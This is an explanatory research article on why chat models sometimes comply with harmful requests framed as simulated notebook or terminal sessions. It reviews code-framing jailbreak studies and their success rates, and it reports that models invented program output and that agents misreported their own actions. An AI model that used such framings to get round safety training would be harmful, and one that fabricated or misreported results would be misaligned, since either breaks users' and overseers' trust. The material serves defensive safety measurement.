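# Simulated code sessions and language-model safety behaviour

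## What is a simulated session, and how does a chat model read it?

A simulated session is text that looks like the record of a notebook, interpreter or terminal, which someone gives a language model to continue. It contains commands and results, but a computer may never have run the commands. Most uses are harmless. A student might want to know what a line of Python would print, or a hobbyist might want to play with an imaginary computer. The format matters for safety because a chat model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) sometimes answers a harmful request in a simulated session even though it declines the same request in plain words.

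A refusal is a reply that declines a request, and safety training is the later stage of training that teaches a model when to refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should have made it refuse. The layout of a request can affect whether a model refuses it, and the explanation starts with what a language model computes.

### One token after another

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A few hundred rounds of this make a paragraph. The probability of a whole text is then a product of small steps:

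P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends only on the tokens before it and on the model's weights, the numbers that training has set.

Training begins with pre-training on an enormous body of text. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The text includes books, web pages and code, as well as what programmers publish around code, such as tutorials with the printed result under each example, notebooks saved with their outputs, and forum posts with an error message pasted in. A model that predicts such documents well has learned what tends to follow what in them.

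Pre-training produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives an example from 2020, when someone who sent GPT-3 the question "What is 1+1?" might have got back "What is 2+2?", since a list of sums is a likely document. People worked around this by simulating a transcript, which is how the chat assistant began. They typed a label for a user, then the question, then a label for an assistant with nothing after it. Because pre-training text was full of dialogue, an answer became the likely continuation.

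Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant. Instruction training continues the same process on example conversations in which the assistant does what the user asks, and safety training adds cases in which it should refuse. *Jailbroken* (2023) gives an example in which a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, and the reply opens with a line about providing "helpful and responsible information". OpenAI (2025) states in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that language models can continue any input and that it has fine-tuned its own on conversations, in which they play only the assistant.

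### How a chat becomes a single stream

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives one string. A chat template joins the messages, using fixed markers to show where each one starts and ends and which role it comes from. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, shows the same short chat prepared for two models that share one base model. The first model's format puts markers around the user's messages, and the assistant's text follows them. The second has a labelled marker for each speaker. The guide warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. It also explains that if a programmer forgets the final marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue writing the user's message.

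OpenAI (2025), a guide to the "harmony" format used by the company's gpt-oss models, includes a longer stream in full. It opens with a system message containing the date and some settings, followed by a developer message containing a request for a friendly tone and a list of weather functions. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a line of private reasoning and a call to one of the functions, then stops. Ordinary software looks up the weather and appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) as a tool message. The stream ends with the marker that opens the assistant's next message, and the model resumes predicting from there.

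A message's role also determines how much authority it has. In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, then system messages, developer messages and user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. Under these rules, a user who pastes in a simulated session and asks for the next output is making an ordinary user request. The pasted session counts as quoted text, and the fixed rules against helping with serious harm outrank both. OpenAI says in the same document that its production models do not yet fully match the spec.

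The ranking is hard to apply partly because it has to work through the same channel as everything else. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". Markers are strong evidence about who is speaking, and providers' software stops users from typing the real ones. But they are still evidence inside a text, and Ye and colleagues find that writing style can outweigh them, an effect they call role confusion.

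Even a genuine marker doesn't guarantee who wrote the words. OpenAI's reference for programmers states that messages in the assistant role are presumed to come from the model's earlier turns, but the Model Spec lets developers send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. This can be useful. In Hugging Face's example, a developer starts a reply with the first characters of a data record so that the model completes the record instead of chatting about it. The model has no memory of its past turns apart from the stream, so it receives invented and real history in the same form.

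### What a session record contains

A notebook is a document that holds code and its results together. The programmer types a few lines into an input cell and runs them, and the output appears underneath with a matching number. A session with an interpreter, the program that runs code line by line, alternates between input and output in the same way, usually with a prompt symbol instead of a number. When the code fails, an error message showing the kind of mistake appears in place of the output. The programmer usually then enters a corrected version and gets the intended output.

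Here is a small example, with the error message cut to its last line. The programmer wants to add three numbers but has typed one of them in quotation marks, which makes it text.

```
In [1]:  sum([4, 7, "9"])
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'str'

In [2]:  sum([4, 7, 9])
Out[2]:
```

The record breaks off after the second output label. What comes next? In nearly every notebook a model could have met in pre-training, the thing after an output label is a value, so most of the probability goes to values straight away. The input adds up whole numbers, which makes a whole number far likelier than a word or a list. The sum itself is easy and points to 20. The earlier failure plays a part too. A second error would be plausible if the programmer's fix had missed the cause, but the quotation marks have gone, and a record in which somebody finds a mistake and repairs it usually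 goes on to a result that works. A greeting, an apology or a paragraph about the importance of arithmetic would be a very odd thing to find in that position. (All of this is reasoning from how prediction works. Nobody measured these probabilities for this example.)

Prediction favours output that looks correct, and for small sums such output is correct. If the second cell multiplies two eight-digit numbers, the most likely continuation is still a number of about the right length. However, its middle digits may well be wrong, and nothing in the stream checks them.

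A chat model normally receives the record inside a user's message, followed by the marker for the assistant's turn. It can therefore continue the notebook with a bare "20", or continue the surrounding conversation, where the next text might be a sentence explaining that the answer is 20 and why the first attempt failed. A request to continue the record and add nothing else makes the notebook continuation more likely. Refusals are usually part of the conversation, because safety training teaches them mostly as things an assistant says to a person. But records of real sessions can also show a refusal, through a "permission denied" line or an exception, so a model could in principle decline without leaving the format.

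### The terminals inside ChatGPT

Within days of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people found out how far this kind of continuation could go. On December 3, a hobbyist who writes as Nobody5050 described using the chatbot as an interpreter for a home-made programming language (*Building an interpreter for my own programming language in ChatGPT*, 2022). The only existing interpreter, which a friend had written the year before, couldn't handle arrays, and Nobody5050 needed them for a set of daily programming puzzles.

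Two days later the programmer and blogger Simon Willison linked to a more elaborate example by Jonas Degrave, who had asked ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal. Hackaday's *A VM in an AI* (2022) describes the steps. Degrave asked for a list of files and got a list of directories, then created a file containing some text and read it back. Scripts also seemed to run. Willison (2022) notes that by the end, the imaginary machine was returning replies from imaginary versions of ChatGPT.

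The simulated session had no disk, so the file existed only in the conversation. Degrave's command to create it, including its contents, appeared earlier in the text, which made those same words the likely output when a later command displayed the file. A real terminal keeps its state in memory and on disk, while the simulated one has only the transcript. That is enough to keep a short session consistent, but it doesn't protect against an initial wrong result that has become part of the history.

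### Did anything run?

The ChatGPT of those first weeks had no means of running code. Many assistants now do, and the chat window may look much the same either way, so it helps to follow one request through the possibilities. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, quote a user who asked a chatbot for 56 to the power of 79, times 9,206. The chatbot replied with a short Python script. That is ordinary code writing: the model produces a program, makes no claim about its output, and leaves the user to run it. The user then asked what Python would say if someone put the script in. Had the model answered with a long string of digits, that would have been simulated execution, a prediction of what the program would print. (It replied that it had no Python interpreter available, which was true.)

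When a chat model has a code interpreter attached as a tool, the model writes code addressed to the tool and stops. Software outside the model runs the code and inserts the real output into the stream, and the model continues from there. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI describes a Python tool that runs code in a Jupyter notebook, keeps variables between calls, and times out after 120 seconds. The finished stream looks much like a simulated session, with code followed by output. The two differ in who wrote the output, which the tool role records.

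O'Brien and colleagues studied what users believe chatbots can do, using WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers in WildChat used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a plain text interface. The chatbot had no tools, so any claim it made in those logs to have run something is false. The researchers used language models to pick out candidates from 11,429 English conversations involving Python, then read the candidates and kept 754. In 450 of these, a user seemed to assume an ability the chatbot lacked. The most common was web access (221 conversations), and 84 conversations contained a request to run code or supply its literal output.

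The replies to those 84 varied widely. In one conversation, a user asked to see the result of some code, and the model answered "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code" and added plausible output. In another, a user playing a chess-like game asked for a random number from 1 to 8 to decide a rook's move, and the model said that the random function had returned 3. When questioned several turns later, it admitted that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". A third user gave eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The model wrote a search script and then an "output" block with two combinations. Both add up to 389, so the output looks correct, but each includes a number that was not on the list.

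In 35.7% of the code-execution conversations, the model stated somewhere that it could not do something of this sort. Not all of the other 64.3% should be counted as fabrication, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which misses softer admissions, and some of the remaining replies gave the right output for a few easy lines without saying how. When users asked for a picture or a sound, the share of conversations with an explicit refusal rose to 62.9%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because a text-only chatbot can fake a program's output, which is just more text, more easily than it can fake a picture. They also caution that their labelling rules favoured conversations in which the model had not simply handed over a script, and that other models may behave differently. The models studied, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations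 old.

None of those users was attempting an attack. The logs show that chat models, after training as assistants, still made up output for programs that had never run, and sometimes vouched for it.

### Jailbreaks, injections and personas

A simulated session becomes a jailbreak when it calls for output the model should refuse to write. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and Willison (2024) objected that they are different. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definition of jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application built on top of a model, which works because the application combines a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text from someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line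 in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. Approving a CV isn't harmful in itself, but the candidate had no authority to give the model that instruction.

Not everyone separates the two terms. OWASP, a software-security organisation, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list of risks, as the programming tutorial site Real Python points out. Willison's distinction is more useful here because it separates two questions that a session record can raise. If a user types the record, the question is whether the model keeps to its rules about content. If an assistant opens a file or web page containing the record while doing a job for someone else, the same text can also raise the question of whose instructions the assistant is following.

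Session framing also resembles an older technique, persona role play, in which the user asks the model to be somebody. *Jailbroken* places elaborate role play, such as a character called DAN, at one end of the range of known attacks. In a harmless example from Hugging Face's guide, a chatbot instructed to talk like a pirate is asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. It replies in pirate dialect that humans cannot eat helicopters. A persona changes who is speaking, but the character is still in a conversation and can still correct a bad question or decline to answer it.

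Unlike a persona prompt, a session record changes the kind of document. It has inputs and outputs, but no character who might object and no listener to hear an objection. The distinction blurs in practice, since Degrave got his terminal by asking ChatGPT to act as one, just as people ask it to act as a pirate. But a terminal is an unusual persona because it is supposed to return only output.

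## How much does code or session framing change compliance?

Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which it produces a harmful answer. The judge that decides which answers count can be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. The effect of a code framing is the difference between its success rate and the rate for the same requests put in plain words. For example, a 70% rate with the code framing is an increase of 65 percentage points if the plain requests succeed 5% of the time, but only 10 points if they succeed 60% of the time.

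No controlled study seems to have compared a request presented as a notebook record, with its errors and corrections, to the same request in plain words. The available measurements cover related framings: code for the model to complete, requests written as database queries, and agents that run real commands.

### From 2023 to 2025

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that prompts built around executing a program succeeded 69.0% of the time, the lowest rate among ten patterns of jailbreak prompt. The highest was 93.5%, for prompts that asked ChatGPT to simulate being jailbroken. The researchers collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website, sorted them into the ten patterns, and combined each prompt with 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They put every combination to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 five times, for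 a total of 31,200 queries, and judged the replies by hand.

The 69.0% success rate for program execution represents 276 successes in 400 attempts, which matches two prompts tested on one model (2 prompts × 40 questions × 5 attempts). Other counts in the same table are too high for GPT-4, so the model was almost certainly GPT-3.5. Two of the eight prohibited uses, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, had no working restriction, so every jailbreak "succeeded" on them. Without those two, program execution drops to 176 out of 300, or 58.7%, and the top pattern drops to 91.3%. The average also covers only two prompts and describes neither, because on several questions one worked in all five attempts and the other in none.

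Liu and colleagues attribute the low rate to confusion. ChatGPT sometimes explained what the program did without answering the prohibited question, so a failed attempt wasn't always a refusal. They also tried some plain requests on GPT-4. For illegal activities, none of 25 plain requests succeeded, compared with 69.6% of 1,950 jailbreak attempts. For adult content, the figures were 20% and 69.4%. The jailbreak figures pool all 78 prompts, so the gain from the program framing alone could be larger or smaller.

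A year later, Ren, Gao and colleagues tested code much more systematically in *Exploring Safety Generalization Challenges of Large Language Models via Code* (2024). Their attack, CodeAttack, turns a request into a code-completion task. They ran it on eight models from the GPT, Claude and Llama-2 families, once for each of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a common test set of harmful instructions. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with human judges 95% of the time.

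The researchers tried three ways of writing a request into the code. The version most like an ordinary sentence succeeded on 51% of requests on average, a less sentence-like one on 68%, and the least sentence-like on 78%. They conclude that safety training generalizes less well the less the input resembles natural language. Their headline success rate of more than 80% on every model counts only the version that worked best on each, and the rate for the older of the two GPT-4 models was exactly 80%. The most sentence-like version succeeded on only 12% of requests with the newer GPT-4 and 24% with Claude 2. Switching to a less common programming language raised the Claude 2 figure to 74%.

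The trend has exceptions. The smaller Llama-2 model's failure rate fell from 88% to 54% at the last step because it often lost track of the request. Greater skill with code also seems to make a model more likely to fail. CodeLlama, a version of the larger Llama-2 model with extra training on code, failed on 93% of the most sentence-like inputs, compared with 40% for the original.

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Making Them a Malicious Database*, tested QueryAttack, a method that rewrites requests as structured queries in the style of nine programming and query languages. A GPT-4 judge scored answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. Across the six models in the main comparison, the attack succeeded on 65.8% to 95.6% of AdvBench requests with the best single style for each model, and on 73.6% to 99.6% when the style could vary. On o1, an early reasoning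 model, it succeeded on 50% of a subset of 50 requests.

The query's distance from English mattered less in Zou and colleagues' tests than in CodeAttack. They compared styles on four models, and the harmfulness scores barely changed on three of them. The fourth, a Llama model, refused more often when the style read more like English. Their prompts also contained worked examples and an educational setting, so the query format wasn't the only factor. The same paper lists earlier CodeAttack results on other models, including 89% on GPT-4o and 2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. That gap is far wider than any between the three versions of the attack.

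The closest direct record of a simulated session is 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Terminal Simulation" Tactic*, disclosed to Mozilla's bug-reporting programme for AI in March 2025 and published that September. It gives test scores of 98.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on copyrighted text and 73.0 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on an illegal-drugs test. It does not give the number of attempts or a baseline for plain requests.

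### Newer models

In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. They compared their own method with 14 existing jailbreaks on the same harmful requests. The strongest existing jailbreak reached 51%.

Wu and colleagues showed four models an incomplete programming task and its error output in a single prompt, and drew fully harmful answers 92% of the time on average. This is the closest setup in the recent literature to a notebook with a failed cell waiting for repair. It doesn't isolate the effect of the layout, though, because the prompt also gives the model a job to finish and a professional reason for the content. The researchers also included only tasks that had already made at least one open model fail.

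The models were also tested as agents that could run the program. Averaged over three tasks, Grok 4.1's failure rate fell from 96.7% with the pasted error to 74.3% with a real run, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 94.0% to 77.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose slightly, from 87.7% to 91.7%, and GPT-5.2's barely changed. The agents could take any number of steps, while the pasted version allowed only one, so the real interpreter was not the only difference between the two setups.

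Ready-made obfuscations rarely work on later models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), roughly 50,000 such attempts per model produced 80 answers from Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 from Fable 5 (0.04%) that at least four of five judges agreed were harmful. Plain persuasion, with no obfuscation, succeeded more often, at 3.00% on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, the newest model tested.

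New code framings can still achieve high success rates. The framing in *CodeMimicry* (2026) succeeded 96.25% of the time on average, with about one and a half queries per request, and 74.29% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model tested. That model is more than a year old, so the figure may not apply to current models. Published framings may become less effective as developers train against them, while unfamiliar ones may start with high success rates, but these studies used different models and judges, so they can't establish whether this happens. Either way, a success rate applies only to a particular framing, model and date.

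### Tests with a real interpreter

A model with a code interpreter can cause actual damage, and researchers can inspect the machine afterwards. In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) gave seven OpenAI and Google models an interpreter and 1,260 prompts requesting jobs that could use up a computer's processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty prompts stated the job directly. The other 1,200 each put an innocent-sounding reason before the request, with 20 reasons for each of 60 different jobs. GPT-4.1 then sorted the results into outcomes such as refusal, faulty code and completed task.

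Refusals were rare, ranging from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini. Yet o4-mini completed 70.2% of the jobs, more than any other model. Indirect wording had no consistent effect across models. o4-mini completed 60.0% of the direct jobs and 70.7% of the indirect ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 25.0% and 16.0%. Many more of Gemini's indirect jobs than its direct ones ran out of time, and Google's interpreter stops after 30 seconds. Since the direct and indirect prompts described different jobs, neither difference can be attributed to wording alone.

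It's also debatable how many of these jobs the models should have refused. One "direct" prompt asks the model to encode and decode an array of random numbers repeatedly for 90 to 150 seconds, and Chua kept every prompt within the normal limits of such interpreters. CIRCLE is good evidence that models with an interpreter seldom refuse wasteful work. But it includes no test without the interpreter and no simulated session, so it can't show whether the code setting is the reason.

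*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) ran 57,000 cases on two open-source agents that write and execute code inside an isolated container. It presented the same tasks as ordinary instructions, as step-by-step descriptions of code, and as code. An attack counted as successful only if a check of the container found the intended effect. Attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time as ordinary instructions, 62.5% as code descriptions and 48.4% as code.

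Actual code succeeded least often, which is the opposite of the trend in CodeAttack. This is partly because one of the two agents scans code for forbidden syntax before running it. In the direct attacks, that agent rejected about 37.5% of the code but only 14.6% of the descriptions. On the agent without a scan, GPT-3.5 was most vulnerable to raw code, which succeeded 90.0% of the time. A request written as code can therefore get past a model and still be blocked by the software around it. CodeAttack's tests involved no such software.

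Ba and colleagues also tested a fabricated conversation history. With ordinary instructions, the average success rate was 59.4% for a direct attack and 73.3% when the fabricated history came before it. The rate rose by 5 to 21 points in all seven pairings of agent and model. When the instructions took the form of code descriptions, the rate was about the same without the history (75.5%) as with it (75.4%). The finding applies to simulated sessions only by analogy, because the fabricated history showed an assistant complying with requests, while a notebook record shows a program returning results.

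*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a framing by itself. It contains 117 risky operations for OpenClaw, an agent that works on a real Linux system, and six altered versions of each, for a total of 819 cases. On the unaltered set, success rates for six recent models ranged from 40.64% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 71.51% (DeepSeek-v3.2). Not every success is a safety failure, because an administrator might routinely request some of the operations, such as stopping a remote-login service.

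Two of the alterations in LITMUS told the agent that it was in a security exercise or being debugged. The operations stayed the same, so the change in the success rate should come from the added framing. The rate rose moderately for DeepSeek-v3.2 but fell below the rate for the bare instruction for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An average over the two models would have hidden both effects. LITMUS shows that a technical pretext can have opposite effects on different models. However, its framings were claims in ordinary sentences and included no terminal record, so it doesn't show what effect a transcript would have.

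Zhang and colleagues also compared what each agent wrote with what had happened on the machine, and found two kinds of mismatch that a judge reading only the text would get wrong. In 2.9% to 4.8% of cases, depending on the model, the agent wrote a refusal even though the operation had gone through. In 4.6% to 6.0%, it reported success when nothing had changed, like the chatbots in the WildChat logs that made up output for programs they had never run.

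### What counts as a success

Most studies of code framing can judge compliance only from the model's text, and an answer can contain no refusal phrase and still be useless. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks on three small models with several judges. An attack that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% when a model scored the answers using a rubric for how specific and convincing they were. The researchers read 50 of these answers from one model and found that 31 had simply translated the request back into English.

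Counting every non-refusal as compliance is also a mistake with code prompts, because a model can discuss the code without refusing or giving a harmful answer. A keyword judge would have counted ChatGPT's explanations of programs in 2023 as successful attacks. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a test in which a defence made the models assess each code-format request before answering. One Llama model refused 31.8% of the time and gave a harmful answer 4.7% of the time. In the remaining 63.6% it did neither, and mostly analysed the code. Counting non-refusals as successes would have given a success rate of 68%. Harmful answers can also be mistaken for refusals, since 31% of a Qwen model's harmful answers began with a refusal and then completed the task inside the code.

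A reply that engages with the request may still contain nothing harmful. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), automated attacks had a "technical" success rate of 40.0% on Claude Sonnet 4, but none of the answers contained usable harmful content. For GPT-4o, the technical success rate was 60.9% and the rate of usable harmful content was 45.8%.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

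1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests in plain words, none of which had worked on that model in their main test. They repeated each request 100 times at a common randomness setting, and the rubric judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An attack that gets 100 tries should therefore be compared with plain requests that also get 100 tries. Otherwise, the effect of repetition will look like an effect of the framing.

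Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatches to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The code studies have the same problem. CodeAttack had one try per request in each version, QueryAttack's higher figures come from runs where the style could vary, and the agents in CIRCLE, CIBER and LITMUS faced different tasks, so ranking these framings by their published rates would mean very little.

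### How to isolate the transcript

Even with a perfect judge and equal attempts, we could not isolate the transcript's own effect, because each of these attacks changes several things at once. CodeAttack changes how the request is written, the model's task and the expected format of the answer. QueryAttack adds examples and a setting. Wu and colleagues add a job and an error message. Putting a session record in a tool message instead of a user message also changes its role.

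*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is an example of a more careful method, although it studies the software that developers put around a model. Gringras gave six models largely the same test items, directly and through three kinds of surrounding software, and collected 60,112 scored answers. Gringras published the analysis plan before the main experiment began, decided in advance to count differences within 2 points as no difference, and didn't let the scorer know which set-up an answer came from. Changing the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, though the two formats were also scored differently. Using keywords to identify refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

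A similar test of simulated sessions could use a harmless rule. The system message would tell a model never to name a fruit, and every test request would call for one, such as "What is cider made from?" Researchers would give the same model four versions of each request, all in readable English.

| Version | How the request appears | What the model should return |
|---|---|---|
| A | An ordinary question | Any reply |
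| B | An ordinary question | The answer and nothing else |
| C | A prose account of someone's programming session | The next output and nothing else |
| D | The same session laid out as a notebook record | The next output and nothing else |

The difference in rule-breaking between A and B measures the effect of banning commentary, which leaves less room for a polite refusal. The difference between B and C measures the effect of changing the task from answering a question to continuing someone's work. Only the layout changes between C and D, so that difference measures the effect of the transcript itself. The three differences add up to the total gap between A and D. Another version could move the record from the user's message to a tool message to measure the effect of role, and one more could add an error and its correction.

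Each version needs a control in which the model is allowed to name fruit. If it still can't produce "apple" from the notebook, it may be silent under the rule because it is confused, not because it is following the rule. The researchers should also write several different notebook records, since the two program prompts from 2023 often gave opposite results on the same question. Every version should get the same number of attempts. Answers about fruit are easy to judge, but if the test uses real harmful requests, software should strip the notebook labels from the answers before a judge reads them, and people should check a sample from every version.

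Developers train models heavily to avoid serious harm but don't train them to follow a rule about fruit, so a layout that gets a model to break the fruit rule might not get it to break more important ones. The harmless test shows whether the layout can have an effect. Measuring how large the effect is for dangerous requests would require running the same design with a standard set of harmful requests in a closed setting and publishing only the rates.

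Such a test would need to be large, because recent models fail only rarely on some framings. Say version D succeeds on 4% of 313 requests, which is 12 or 13 answers. The standard error is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 313) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. The simplest 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 1.8% to 6.2%. The Wilson interval, which behaves better when rates are near zero, runs from 2.3% to 6.8%. If version C succeeds on 2%, the gap between the two is 2 points, give or take 2.7 if we treat them as separate samples, and the layout may have had no effect at all. For an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 2% to 4%, separate samples would need roughly 1,140 requests per version. Using the same requests in both versions should bring that down, because requests that are easy or hard in both cancel out.

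These intervals account only for sampling error. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tracks false positives separately because they directly inflate the success rate. At rates this low, false positives can outnumber real successes. If a judge wrongly counts 3% of harmless answers as successes, a true rate of 1% is measured as about 4%. Adding more requests narrows the interval but doesn't correct this error.

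## Why does refusal training carry over poorly to code and transcripts?

Most refusal training for chat models uses conversations, and researchers have proposed several explanations for why refusals don't always carry over to other formats. Most of their evidence comes from other kinds of jailbreaks, so applying it to simulated sessions requires some inference.

### Gaps and conflicts in training

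*Jailbroken* proposed two explanations in 2023. One is mismatched generalization, which occurs when safety training hasn't covered a kind of input that pre-training has. Pre-training uses a larger and more varied body of text, so a model learns many abilities that its refusal examples don't cover. It can then understand a request and answer it "without safety considerations". The paper's examples include requests for unusual output formats such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data.

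The other explanation is competing objectives. A chat model learns to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and some prompts make a refusal both an unlikely continuation and a failure to follow instructions. Part of the conflict comes from the training formula itself. The method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, maximizes roughly

reward − β · (distance from the base model) + γ · (success at predicting pre-training text)

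Human preferences determine the reward, and β and γ weight the other terms. A refusal can score higher on the reward while the text the base model would have written scores higher on the other terms.

Suppose the rule against naming a fruit applies again, and a user pastes in a notebook that looks up what cider is made from, with the last output missing. If the model fills in "apples", the cause could be mismatched generalization, meaning that the model learned to apply such rules in conversations and doesn't apply them in notebooks. It could also be competing objectives, meaning that the rule does affect the model but the instruction to return only output outweighs it. Adding notebooks to the training examples should fix the first problem, but the second could persist even after the model had seen thousands of them.

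*Jailbroken* tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests, and the researchers labelled the answers by hand. Plain requests drew a harmful answer from GPT-4 3% of the time. Dictating an agreeable opening for the reply raised this to 22%, while dictating a neutral greeting raised it only to 6%. Banning the usual wording of refusals raised it to 25%, and reversing those rules brought it down to zero. The effect therefore depended on whether the extra text made a refusal harder to write, not just on its presence.

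*Jailbroken* tested mismatched generalization by encoding requests in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer 34% of the time when both the request and the reply were encoded, compared with 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the reply was. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave a harmful answer 3% of the time, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it couldn't follow the encoding. A gap in safety training matters only if the model has the ability in question, so a more capable model can have more such gaps. *Jailbroken* therefore argues that larger models alone won't solve the problem.

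The studies of code framing only partly support mismatched generalization. Distance from ordinary English mattered for CodeAttack but much less for QueryAttack. Competing objectives better explains how newer models responded to the broken program from Wu and colleagues, because the program gave them a task to finish.

The two explanations are hard to separate, as the case of JSON illustrates. *Jailbroken* lists JSON as a format that safety training may have missed. But it also tested an attack that imposed JSON as a style, and it attributes such attacks to competing objectives, because a model's usual refusals don't fit the style. The JSON attack succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 9% on Claude. Both explanations could apply to a notebook record, which is an unusual place for a request and a poor fit for an apology.

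The researchers had no access to the training data of either model, so their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two explanations as a hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea, hypothesizing that techniques a model resists individually can, in combination, take a request beyond what safety training covers. This possibility matters for code framings because they usually change several things at once.

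### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow alignment. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model at each position in the answer. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was high at the start of the answer and much lower afterwards.

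These models also began nearly all their refusals the same way. Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests, and Gemma with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues started the replies of the base models, which had received no safety training, with refusal openings. With the most effective of five openings, the rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training could get good results by teaching little more than the opening.

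The weakness appears when the reply doesn't start with a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

The arithmetic of next-token prediction explains how a model can look safe and still have this weakness. For a given prompt, grouping all the tokens after the first gives

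P(reply) = P(first token) · P(remaining tokens | first token)

The probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so one small factor can make the whole product small. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which training sets the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The full answer then has probability 0, but if the first token were already in the context, the model would produce the rest.

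The fruit rule shows what this could mean for a notebook. In a conversation, the reply to "What is cider made from?" can open with a refusal. In a notebook, the output would normally be a quoted string, so its first token would be a quotation mark. That token doesn't break the rule, but it takes the place where a refusal would have started. The table below uses invented numbers for the two factors.

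| Situation | Chance that the reply opens as an answer | Chance that it then names the fruit | Chance of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, shallow training | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.027 |
| Notebook, shallow training | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Notebook, training that also affects later tokens | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Notebook, training that teaches refusal through an error message | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |

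The chance of breaking the rule rises about 32-fold from the first row to the second, although the model is no more likely to name a fruit once it has started to answer. The third row has the same notebook opening, but the model can still stop after the quotation mark. In the last row, the model has learned that an output cell can also hold a refusal in the form of an error.

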